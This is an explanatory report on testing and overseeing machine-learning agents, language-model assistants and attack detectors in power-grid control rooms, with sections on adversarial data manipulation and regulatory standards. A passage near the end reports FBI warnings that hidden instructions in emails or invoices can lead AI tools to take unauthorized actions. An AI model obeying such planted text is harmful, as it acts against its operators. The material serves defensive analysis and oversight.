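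Evaluations should report the number of blackouts alongside the average, just as forecasters should report their worst misses alongside the mean error. But 24 weeks are far too few to show that an agent is safe. By the rule of three, showing that blackouts occur less than once in 20 years takes 60 years without one, or about 3,100 weeks. Simulation can supply that many, since the organizers gave participants hundreds of simulated years for training. However, lines in those simulations would need to fail about as often as they do on a real grid, and the contest's opponent disconnected them far more often than real faults do.

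Marot and colleagues also tested agents on the same grid with and without the opponent.

| Agent | Trained with the opponent | Score without the opponent | Score with the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, second contest of 2020 | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, second contest of 2020 | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Third-place agent, second contest of 2020 | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Baidu, spring 2020 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
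| Fixed rule that only reconnects lines | – | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent that had trained without an opponent lost two thirds of its score when it faced one. The others lost between 14% and 39%. This is a covariate shift, because the agent's inputs include the list of lines in service, and it had rarely seen these combinations of outages in training. Training on line outages clearly helped, though the teams had also improved their agents in other ways between the two contests.

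In one December week, the opponent disconnected a major line at 6 a.m. Baidu's agent made 20 changes over the next four hours, some in sequences of three to five, and was the only agent to keep the grid running. The grid then blacked out after a later line loss. The organizers thought a human could probably have handled that loss, and concluded that such an agent would be better as an operator's assistant than as a replacement.

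### Agents that warn of their own failure

The 2021 contest tested whether an agent could warn an operator when the agent was likely to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. An agent could raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget," which refilled at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. A later alarm would leave an operator too little time to study the problem. A blackout without a valid alarm carried a 200-point penalty on the alarm score, which made up 30% of the total.

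The grid blacked out in eight of the 24 weeks under each of the two best agents. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its blackouts, and the runner-up before four. The winner's recall was 63%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 91%. Its last alarm came only 10 minutes before each of the three blackouts it missed, often because the grid collapsed soon after a line loss.

Precision was much lower. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the contest, so only about one alarm in 16 gave valid warning of a blackout. Some of the others may have flagged real problems that the agent then fixed itself. But an operator who interrupted other work for each alarm would usually have found that the agent could manage without help.

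A further experiment suggests that better agents are harder to supervise with simple alarms. One rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for an agent that tried to fix problems. Simulating possible line losses in advance raised these figures to 21 and 13. The active agent resolved the obvious problems, so its remaining failures were harder to predict.

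These tests used an attention budget in place of a human operator. The results show how well agents predict their own blackouts in simulation, but not whether a person who received the alarm could have prevented one.

### AI4REALNET's tests

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing ways to test such assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and has a budget of about €4 million. Its evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report up to September 2025. The indicators cover the agent's reliability and the operator's workload and trust.

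The project separates robustness, an agent's ability to keep performing when its inputs are wrong, from resilience, its ability to recover afterward. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested both by altering the readings an existing agent received on a simulated 14-bus grid while leaving the grid itself unchanged.

In the mildest test, a fault began at about one step in five, making a random reading fail or become inaccurate for half an hour on average. The agent survived about 95% as long as it did with correct data. When a new fault began at every step, the agent changed about 34 actions per 1,000 steps, compared with six in the mildest test. The new actions had almost nothing in common with the originals, scoring 0.005 or less on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. An operator would have seen the advice change suddenly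 to something unrelated.

The researchers also used a program that had learned which disturbances did the most harm, and the agent's survival time fell below 30% of normal. Random faults had made the worst case look far milder than it was, as random load samples did for optimal power flow. The agent often regained its earlier performance after a disturbance, but only if the grid had not already failed.

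Tjhay and colleagues leave the pass marks to be set in later work with the system's prospective users. Without pass marks, the indicators can rank two agents but cannot show that either is good enough for a control room.

The project's software for operators, AINETUS, combines agents with a display of their recommendations and a model that predicts when an agent will fail. In February, Bessa (2026) reported in *AINETUS* that the project had developed and tested the components and planned to integrate them on a computer at RTE in April. The project has since released the software as open source, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. The official report describes how to test the system with human operators but gives no results.

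### Advice in working control rooms

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, already uses a tool that recommends layout changes, but the tool calculates them by optimization rather than machine learning. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations and plans for the next day. The tool simulates the possible layouts and offers several plans that balance line loading against the amount of switching. The plans often reduced the calculated load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

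The tool could have produced 20 to 30 new plans every day, but operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar one before using it. TenneT therefore gave them a shortlist, which it updates about once a month after reviewing new plans with them. This loses some of the benefit of optimization but gives operators time to check the advice. In related work, *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) asked operators whether they would carry out proposed layouts and turned the reasons for refusal into constraints.

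The team that won the 2022 contest proposed a similar role for its agent in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023). The agent ranks possible actions in less than three seconds, and the operator can test them in simulation before confirming one.

Thirteen transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States were using tools to choose grid layouts, according to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's grid operator, NESO. Only a few had begun to use machine learning for this. All the tools were still in test environments or gave control rooms limited support, usually through staff who ran the simulations and passed on advice.

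None of these sources reports a learned agent acting on a transmission grid without human approval. NESO interviewed nine operators and studied others through published material, so its review is good evidence that such use is at least uncommon, though it could have missed an unpublished trial.

### Language models and the eGridGPT proposal

A language model could help operators with other tasks, such as finding the right procedure or explaining a flood of alarms. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), from a team led by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now NLR), proposes an assistant for control rooms. It would read procedures and suggest actions, then test them in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with the real grid. The operator would see a recommendation only after this test.

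Checking a language model's proposals with a power flow simulation addresses one serious weakness of these models, which is that they can state false information fluently. If the assistant proposes opening a line and the simulation shows an overload, the check can reject the proposal. But the simulation covers only the physical effects of an action. If the assistant leaves out a step that protects a maintenance crew, or misreads which substation an alarm came from, the proposed switching could still keep every flow within its limits and pass.

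NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) says operators most need help in abnormal conditions. It describes operators matching a problem to a similar past case, studying or simulating a response, and then acting. A language model may find that past case faster than a person. When an event is unlike any in the records, the closest match may be misleading, so the simulation becomes more important.

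There is little published evidence of eGridGPT in operation. *AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, April 2025) presented it as a proof of concept that could communicate with control-room software, and listed utilities as interested. Choi's later slides, *Control Room of the Future*, include an alarm dashboard. *GridMind* describes another research system, built by Argonne National Laboratory, that uses AI agents to help with grid simulations. These prototypes show that a language model can be connected to grid software, but a demonstration can't establish how often its advice would be wrong during a real disturbance.

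EPRI tested general language models on questions that grid engineers should be able to answer. Behr (2025) reported in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* that the models did poorly, especially on difficult open-ended questions, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored best. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. A written exam also leaves out live data, simulation tools and time pressure. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight before control rooms adopt such systems.

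### The operator as a safeguard

All these proposals rely on an operator to reject bad advice. That works only if the operator has time to check the advice, is willing to doubt it, and can still find an alternative.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis by Koster (2025), describes how operators handle time pressure. Koster observed eight operators in a TenneT control room over two half-shifts. In one incident, the load on part of the network rose to 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion, and the operator began preparing a backup plan. At 120%, alarms confirmed the problem, and the operator simulated two switching plans, but neither was good enough. At such moments operators sometimes watched only the chart of line loading, and Koster found that information about longer-term issues got in the way. An operator under this pressure could easily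 leave an agent's explanation of its advice unread.

Agents may also recommend plans that operators can't easily check. Marot and colleagues consider combinations of more than three actions hard for operators to study, and Baidu's agent survived the December line loss partly by using such combinations. It made 20 changes in four hours, which would have given an operator an average of 12 minutes to review each one. Operators may therefore be least able to review the advice that would add most to what they already know.

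Over-reliance can develop even when operators have plenty of time. Koster found that operators regularly compared forecasts with live data, because they were responsible for the outcome and the forecasts were often out of date. A more accurate tool would give them less reason to check. Marot and colleagues warn that the operator of a very reliable system can stop following events closely and, when it fails, may not know what has gone wrong or where. Operators who mostly approve an agent's plans also get less practice making their own, which they would have to do when the agent fails in an unusual situation.

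These concerns are plausible, but the studies described here do not test them in control rooms. Koster's study was qualitative and did not measure how often operators accepted wrong advice or whether their skills declined. AI4REALNET's methods for measuring workload and trust could provide better evidence once the project reports results.

If an agent gives wrong advice in 1 of every 100 cases and operators catch 90% of the errors, they will act on wrong advice in 1 of every 1,000 cases. They may catch a smaller share in an emergency, when errors are more likely and harder to spot. Operators may also miss an error because they are looking at the same faulty reading as the agent.

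Measuring how often operators catch wrong recommendations in service would be slow. The winning agent in 2021 took about 23.5 actions a week. At that rate, if one in 100 recommendations were wrong, an operator would see a wrong one about every four weeks. By the rule of three, operators would have to catch 30 wrong recommendations in a row to show that they miss fewer than one in ten, which would take about two and a half years. A training simulator could present 30 deliberate errors within days, but operators who know they are being tested would probably check more carefully than on a quiet night shift.

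## Attacks on the data and systems that models rely on

An attacker can falsify a reading to mislead both a model and the operator who is supposed to check it. Most of the tests described so far are designed for unfamiliar inputs that arise by accident from weather, equipment or human habit, but an attacker who can alter a model's inputs will look for the ones on which it fails.

### Why average results say little about attacks

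An ordinary test estimates how often a model fails on the inputs it normally meets:

average failure rate = Σ p(x) · failure(x)

Here p(x) is how often input x occurs, and failure(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. If nobody interferes, a utility can accept a model that fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs. But an attacker who finds one of the failing inputs and can feed it to the model can make the model fail every time. The rule of three does not bound the failure rate under attack, because it assumes that future cases arise in the same way as the test cases.

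In the earlier tests of optimal power flow networks and grid-control agents, a deliberate search for the worst case found far more serious failures than random sampling did, even without an attacker.

A control room's state estimator guards against bad data by comparing each measurement with the value implied by all the others and flagging readings that don't fit. Engineers designed this check for broken instruments, and research since 2009 has shown that deliberately falsified measurements can pass it. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) cites repeated findings that small input changes can also make machine-learning classifiers give wrong results, and that a change that works against one model often works against another. Keeping a model secret is therefore only a partial defense. Small input changes can cause errors in forecasting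 models too, and a false demand forecast could leave an operator short of generation.

Manufacturers have grid devices certified against corrupted data and electromagnetic interference, but Hoque and colleagues note that the existing standards do not cover deliberate manipulation of this kind.

### How researchers test attack detectors

Some researchers train models to detect attacks. A detector may learn to recognize known attacks from labeled examples, or it may learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. Testing either kind requires examples of attacks, and researchers have very few real ones. Destructive attacks on grids are rare, nobody can stage one on a live network, and attackers may destroy the evidence. After the 2025 attack in Poland described below, investigators could not recover complete logs from any of the compromised network gateways at the wind and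 solar farms.

Researchers therefore simulate nearly all of their test attacks. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses simulated power flows on standard test grids of 14 to 118 buses, with random noise added to imitate real sensors. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) also uses artificial attacks, but its data is somewhat closer to practice. Its 8,000 snapshots for each network layout follow real demand profiles, mostly from ERCOT, and the layouts differ in which lines have been added or removed.

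Success in simulation is weak evidence that an attack detector will work on a real grid, as it is for a relay. There is more reason to doubt the detector because attackers, unlike lightning, may change their methods in response to it.

Even when researchers use recorded data, the way they divide it can inflate their results. Hoque and colleagues used a public dataset that pairs network traffic with electrical measurements, covering normal operation and five kinds of attack. They cut the recordings into half-second windows and trained a random forest to classify each one. When they shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets, the model's F1 score, averaged over the six classes, was 0.96. When they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones, it fell to 0.88 ± 0.06. Neighboring windows are often nearly identical, so shuffling puts near copies of training windows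 in the test set. Shuffling raised the scores of all five types of model they tried, by more than the better types differed from one another when tested on later windows. A utility comparing products using shuffled tests could easily choose a worse one.

The dataset is also small, with 1,529 usable windows, or less than 13 minutes of data. Only 352 of them, about three minutes, show normal operation. Each class comes from a separate recording, so a model might learn to recognize the recording session instead of the attack. Hoque and colleagues list this as a threat to their results.

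They then tested the detector on inputs that a program had altered to mislead it. The score fell to 0.67 in one version of the test and 0.34 in a harder one. Nobody could produce these alterations on a real grid, so the figures are a pessimistic bound rather than a prediction of performance in service. A separate test on a simulated 14-bus grid allowed only physically possible changes and showed the same pattern of weakness. Two defenses recovered part of the loss: adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, and randomized smoothing, which bases each decision on many slightly noisy copies of the input.

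### What a detector can observe

A detector cannot find an attack that leaves no trace in its inputs. Hoque and colleagues tested this on real traffic that used a common grid communication protocol. A detector given only which devices were communicating, how often, and with what type of message caught 87% to 98% of attacks that disturbed the pattern of traffic, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values being reported. A larger neural network would not help much, because the detector's inputs don't include those values.

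Electrical measurements fill part of this gap, because the readings have to be consistent with the physics of the network. But on the simulated 14-bus grid, one class of falsified measurements went undetected in traffic patterns, reported values and physical readings.

Comparing the estimated state of the grid with its normal behavior can still help detect manipulation. Hoque and colleagues tried two such comparisons, one with the recent trend and one with the combinations of voltages that normally occur together. In the hardest setting on a simulated 118-bus grid, the trend test caught 14% of manipulations and the voltage-combination test caught 48%. The voltage-combination test caught all of them in easier settings. Both tests had a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Normal combinations of voltages change when an operator switches lines or new solar farms connect, so a utility would have to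 measure how many alarms these changes cause before relying on either test.

### Attack types missing from the training data

Detectors that learn what is normal are attractive mainly because they should, in principle, notice attacks that nobody has seen before. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) examined whether this holds for machine-learning detectors in industrial control systems. Published studies had reported detection rates above 99%, but many had trained and tested their models on the same types of attack. When the researchers tested detectors on a type of attack left out of training, detection rates fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some types.

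These detectors were for industrial systems in general, and the low rates apply only to some attacks. Still, the finding is a strong reason to distrust a detection rate unless the test includes attacks that were absent from training. *Topology-Transferable Detection* includes such attacks by training five conventional detectors on one family of falsified measurements and testing them on another.

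Leaving out one known attack is an imperfect substitute for testing against a new one, because researchers can only leave out attacks that someone has already thought of. The detection rate for a new attack could be higher or lower. Real attackers do find new methods, such as the route into the network at one of the Polish plants, which investigators believe nobody had previously observed in a real attack.

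### False alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% is convenient for comparing detectors in research but far too high for a control room. At that rate, a detector that checked the grid every five minutes would give staff about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 5,000 a year. A grid operator might go many years without an attack of the kind the detector was built to find. To limit false alarms to one a month, the developer would have to cut the rate to about 0.01%, which would probably make the detector miss more attacks.

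Most test sets contain far too many attacks to reveal this problem. One comparison in *Topology-Transferable Detection* uses 1,200 test samples of each class, so half the samples are attacks. Precision on such a set would be much higher than in service, as it was for equipment failures.

Short recordings of normal operation also cannot establish that a detector's false alarm rate is acceptably low. Suppose a detector raised no false alarms on the 352 normal windows in Hoque and colleagues' dataset. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be close to 0.9% per window, which is more than 1,400 false alarms a day, since a day contains 172,800 half-second windows. The rate could be even higher because neighboring windows are not independent. Running the detector in monitoring mode for several months, as with relays, would give a utility better evidence about false alarms but almost none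 about missed attacks.

False alarms waste time, and staff who have investigated hundreds of them will probably look less carefully at the next one. During a storm or an equipment failure, unusual readings may set off the detector when operators have the least attention to spare.

### Cyberattacks on grids in Ukraine and Poland

The best-known attacks on a power grid took place in Ukraine. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies for several hours, according to US government investigators. In December 2016, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Both showed that a purely digital intrusion can cause a physical outage. The attackers went after ordinary control systems, and machine learning was not a known target in either case.

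A more recent attack hit Poland on December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, describes coordinated attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers damaged equipment at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, including protective relays in two cases. Local network operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

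The grid stayed stable, and CERT Polska reports that it would have even if all 30 farms had stopped producing. At the large heat and power plant, security software detected and blocked the attackers' data-destroying program. The detection came late, however, since signs of suspicious activity had appeared several months earlier.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed an attack on another heat and power plant, serving 50,000 residents. The attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff responded quickly, the outage was short and the heat supply continued. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

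Some analysts disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the infrastructure used in the attack overlapped heavily with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* links to Russia's FSB security service. Other firms suspect Sandworm, a different group linked to Russia.

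CERT Polska's accounts describe damage to control and communication equipment and to stored data, and do not identify a machine-learning model as a target. This is only weak reassurance about future attacks, because most models on the grid still advise people and do not control anything directly, so an attacker who wants to cause an outage has had little reason to target them. A manipulated forecast would also be harder to recognize as an attack than a destroyed controller, because it might look like an ordinary error.

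An attack can affect a model without being aimed at it. A forecast that relied on live readings from the Polish wind and solar farms would have lost many of those readings on the same morning. Sensors normally fail at only a few sites at a time, and a test that removes one sensor at random would not show how a model handles losing 30 sites together. The N-1 rule, which covers the loss of any single component, has the same limitation because an attacker can disable several at once.

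### The warnings of late 2026

US agencies have warned that attackers are using AI. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alert dated November 30, covers software that uses language models to carry out stages of an attack automatically. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) reported AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide.

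Neither warning reports a power outage, and CISA's alert does not single out electricity. The agency says the tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses. They increase the speed of attacks, the number of organizations attacked and the variety of routes attackers try. Detectors trained on known techniques may therefore remain somewhat useful, but more frequent attacks and different timing would both be distribution shifts, and results from before the autumn of 2026 may no longer apply.

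Much of the advice is ordinary security practice, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet, dividing networks into separate parts and installing updates promptly. CISA also recommends storing logs on a separate, protected platform, which would help preserve the kind of evidence that investigators lost in Poland.

Some of the FBI's advice is harder to apply to a grid. It recommends that organizations automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems, with staff reviewing the action afterward, because a person may be too slow to stop an automated attack. A false alarm on an office network would interrupt someone's work, but in a control room it could cut operators off from the measurements they need to run the grid. Protective relays involve a similar trade-off between speed and false alarms. A utility could reasonably automate the response on its business network and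 require human approval for control systems.

The FBI also warns that text from outside an organization, such as an email or an invoice, can contain hidden instructions that cause an AI tool to take unauthorized actions. It recommends designing any tool that reads such text so that it cannot change system settings without a person's approval. This warning applies to the language-model assistants proposed for control rooms. Checking an assistant's advice in a power flow simulation would not catch an action that discloses confidential information.

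### Guidance on AI in operational technology

A year earlier, nine agencies from seven countries had published broader advice for all critical infrastructure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with partners including Australia's cybersecurity center, covers operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

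The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the model and the model has no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the model then has no direct path to the equipment. This design suits a demand forecast or a ranking of cables by risk, since people read the output and decide what to do. It cannot fully protect a model that controls equipment, because the model's commands have to reach the control network.

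The agencies advise organizations to know where training data is stored, keep it under their control and restrict who can change it, so that nobody can corrupt a model by altering the data. Collecting data from many sites in one place is also risky, because an attacker who steals it can plan a more precise attack. The agencies also recommend updating models regularly with new operational data. This helps with natural shift, but altered data could enter the model with each update. They advise validating revised models in simulation before use. For a model rebuilt as often as Con Edison's feeder ranking, this validation would have to be automatic.

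Utilities often buy equipment with models already built in, some of which need an internet connection. The guidance encourages buyers to require suppliers to:

- disclose which AI features a product contains and where the models run
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- explain whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier
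- let the operator turn AI features off.

Such terms could also help with innocent faults, such as the one that followed ERCOT's software upgrade in 2022.

The agencies want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control when a model fails, with thresholds for switching set in advance. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills that manual operation requires. Switching to conventional software also doesn't help if it reads the same falsified measurements. The advice to train staff to check a model against other sensors, or their own senses, is therefore especially useful against manipulation, though it is easier to follow inside a power plant than in a control room hundreds of miles from the equipment.

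The agencies are more cautious about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also recommend limiting how much any AI system actively controls equipment without a person involved.

They advise testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production. They consider it vital for operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of real events. Their worked example is a fictional system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. They say its erroneous alarms should be "rare", but they give no number for this and set no limit on missed failures. A utility could meet both targets because few generators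 failed that year, which would show little about the model.

The guidance is voluntary, unlike the cybersecurity standards that apply to much of the North American grid. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are written mainly for office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

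## What North American reliability standards require of automatic systems

North America has mandatory grid standards because of a blackout on August 14, 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in Ontario and eight US states. Two computer systems failed that afternoon, without a cyberattack, and operators did not learn how much trouble the grid was in until it was too late to prevent the blackout.

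### The blackout of August 2003

In 2004, a joint US–Canadian task force reconstructed the day. The first failure was at MISO, which oversaw the grid in northern Ohio. Shortly after noon, its state estimator stopped producing a usable result because it still listed an Indiana line as in service after the line had tripped. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. A colleague later noticed, but the program failed again because its data was missing a second outage. It did not work properly until 4:04 p.m.

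The second failure was at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began. At 2:14 p.m. its alarm software went into an endless loop. The server failed at 2:41, and its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted the main server at 3:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarms were still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether they were receiving alarms.

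Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and tripped. FirstEnergy's operators heard of problems by telephone but gave the calls too little weight because their own screens showed no alarms. Just before 4:06, a relay registered an overload on a fourth line as a fault and disconnected the line. The blackout then spread across the region in about seven minutes. The task force found that disconnecting customers using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have prevented the blackout.

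GE said afterward that its alarm software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. By the rule of three, that record implies a failure rate below about one per million hours. Across 100 control rooms using the software, that rate would still allow a failure every 14 months.

### Voluntary rules become mandatory

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided for mandatory reliability standards to replace the industry's voluntary rules. In February 2006, FERC issued rules for certifying an organization to write and enforce the standards. It certified NERC later that year, and the first standards became enforceable in 2007. By April 2024, more than 1,800 organizations had to document their compliance with more than 100 standards, according to NERC's filing to the Department of Energy, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*.

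The law covers the bulk power system and excludes local distribution. Con Edison's manholes and most of the local lines with PG&E's fast-trip settings are therefore outside NERC's jurisdiction, no matter how much a model influences how they are run.

Four standards come closest to providing the oversight an autonomous system would need. PRC-012 covers remedial action schemes, PRC-004 relay errors, TOP-010 real-time data and alarms, and CIP-010 changes to computer systems. NERC wrote all four for conventional equipment and software.

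### One scheme from proposal to retirement

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the text of PRC-012-2, gives two short examples that can be combined to describe one scheme. Suppose a power plant that can produce 900 megawatts sends its output to a city over two lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts. Under the N-1 rule, the operator would normally have to limit the plant to about 500 megawatts. A remedial action scheme allows it to run at full output. The scheme arms itself when the combined flow exceeds 500 megawatts and immediately disconnects 400 megawatts of generation if either line then trips.

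Before the scheme goes into service, its owner must send a detailed description to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees a wide area of the grid. The description covers the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes, the studies behind the design and how the owner will test it. The coordinator has four full calendar months to respond, unless the two agree on another schedule. Before using the scheme, the owner must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator raises. NERC assigned the review to the coordinator because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than others to have a stake in the scheme.

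The reviewer has to consider two kinds of hardware failure. The first causes the scheme to act when it should not. For example, a faulty sensor might report that a working line is out, causing the scheme to disconnect 400 megawatts. The grid must stay stable, with no cascading outages and with all equipment and voltages within their limits. The second prevents the scheme from acting when it should, for example because a communication link is dead when a line trips. The grid must still perform as well as it would have with the scheme working, which usually means installing duplicate equipment. Both tests are less strict for a "limited impact" scheme, one whose errors cannot cause cascading outages or instability.

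After the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, the owner has 120 days to analyze the event. The analysis must establish whether:

- the conditions on the grid called for action
- the scheme responded as designed
- its action solved the problem
- it caused any unintended harm.

If the analysis finds a deficiency, the owner must submit a plan to correct it within six months of reporting it. The owner must also test the whole scheme at least every six years, or every 12 if the scheme has limited impact. At least every five years, the planning coordinator, which studies the future network, must check that the scheme still works as intended and doesn't interfere with other schemes.

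If one of these evaluations finds that the scheme should arm at 450 megawatts instead of 500, the owner can change that number without a new review. Suppose the utility later connects new customers partway along one line, so the scheme now has to monitor three line sections. NERC classes this change in logic as a functional modification, so the owner must go through the full review again. If a new line makes the scheme unnecessary years later, the owner must still show why the grid can do without it and get the coordinator's approval to retire it.

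These rules took more than 17 years to put in place. Henneberg and Erwin recount in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that FERC found the earlier version unenforceable because it was a "fill in the blank" standard, which left regional bodies to supply the criteria. FERC approved the replacement in *Order No. 837* (2017), and it took effect in January 2021, after the 36 months allowed by NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2*.

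### Replacing the preset logic with a learned model

A reviewer can check the original two-line scheme completely. Its logic depends on three yes-or-no facts, which combine in eight ways.

| Armed | Line A | Line B | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | In or out of service | In or out of service | None (four cases) |
| Yes | In service | In service | None |
| Yes | Out | In service | Disconnect 400 MW |
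| Yes | In service | Out | Disconnect 400 MW |
| Yes | Out | Out | Disconnect the whole plant |

Monitoring a third line section raises the number of cases to 16. By contrast, a neural network that reads 50 measurements, each rounded to ten levels, has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs. Formal verification, where it is fast enough to use, would cover only a stated region of those inputs.

PRC-012 might not apply to a learned model. The standard covers remedial action schemes, which NERC's glossary defines as designed to detect predetermined system conditions, and a learned model has no list of such conditions. This argument is weak for a model that replaced the logic in this example, because the owner would still know which line losses the model was meant to handle. It is stronger for an agent like those in RTE's competitions, which can rearrange the network in response to almost any combination of flows.

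If the standard did apply, its test for unwanted operation would work well for a learned model. The reviewer can assume that the model will at some point give the wrong output and check whether the grid could withstand losing 400 megawatts. The answer depends on what the model can disconnect, so the reviewer doesn't need to understand how the model works. This is a good reason to limit the actions available to any learned controller.

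The test for failure to operate is harder to pass. If a line trips and the model does nothing, the other line, rated for 500 megawatts, has to carry 900. A duplicate computer helps if the first one breaks down, but two copies of the same model will misjudge the same input in the same way, much as FirstEnergy's backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state. An owner could install the conventional logic as a backup. The model would then be useful only if it improved on the eight-case table, for example by disconnecting less than 400 megawatts of generation when the grid doesn't need to lose that much.

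Analysis after each operation mostly suits a learned model because it starts from what happened on the grid, but it is hard to decide whether the model "responded as designed." An engineer can check preset logic by comparing the action with the table. For a neural network, the engineer can run the recorded inputs through a saved copy, but this shows only that the network would give the same answer again. The owner would also have to keep every version it had used.

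The longer intervals are poorly suited to learned models, which can lose accuracy much sooner, as the French demand forecasts did within days of the 2020 lockdown. The five-year evaluation does cover one form of concept shift, because it includes checking whether the scheme still suits a network that may have changed.

The standard does not settle whether retraining a neural network requires a review. A change in logic requires one unless it only corrects an error, while a change in the arming level does not. Treating retraining like a change in the arming level is hard to justify, because retraining can alter the response to any input, whereas a reviewer can see exactly which cases change when the level moves from 500 to 450 megawatts. A vendor might still describe retraining as an adjustment of settings, since the network's weights are numbers, as an arming level is. If every retraining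 needed a review of up to four months, most owners would rarely retrain their models. Updates every four hours, like those to Con Edison's feeder ranking, would be impossible.

### Relay misoperations

PRC-004 applies only after an event. When a protective relay operates a circuit breaker on the bulk power system, the breaker's owner generally has 120 days to determine whether the relay equipment misoperated. A misoperation can be a failure to trip, a slow trip or an unnecessary trip. If the cause is unclear, the owner must investigate at least once every two calendar quarters until it finds the cause or formally declares that it cannot. Once it knows the cause, it has 60 days to produce a corrective plan or explain why one would not help.

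The regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards publish the results. WECC, which covers western North America, recorded 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that the Midwest Reliability Organization's rate was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, and that its staff expected a similar rate for 2025. NERC still considers misoperations a concern because one can make a disturbance much worse, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025).

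These rates look poor beside the 99.9% success rate that the IEEE's relay committee considered inadequate for machine learning, because they are shares of operations only. They exclude the many times a second that a relay evaluates the line and correctly does nothing. WECC's 53 misoperations amount to about four a week across the whole region, far fewer than the dozens a day that the committee warned of.

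The misoperation rate also depends on how many real faults occur. If a region has 50 misoperations among 1,000 operations in a calm year, its rate is 5%. If a stormy year then brings 60 misoperations among 2,000 operations, the rate falls to 3% even though the number of misoperations rose. A comparison of learned and conventional relays would therefore need to cover the same lines over the same period.

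PRC-004 would cover a relay that uses machine learning without amendment, because the standard defines an error by its result. Correcting the error would be harder. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026) reports that a NERC working group is preparing its first annual analysis of misoperations, which will focus on incorrect settings and relay failures. An engineer who finds an incorrect setting can fix it and check other relays for the same mistake. If a neural network misjudges a waveform, there may be no single defect to fix, and retraining could introduce new errors elsewhere. Owners might therefore declare more often that they could not find a cause.

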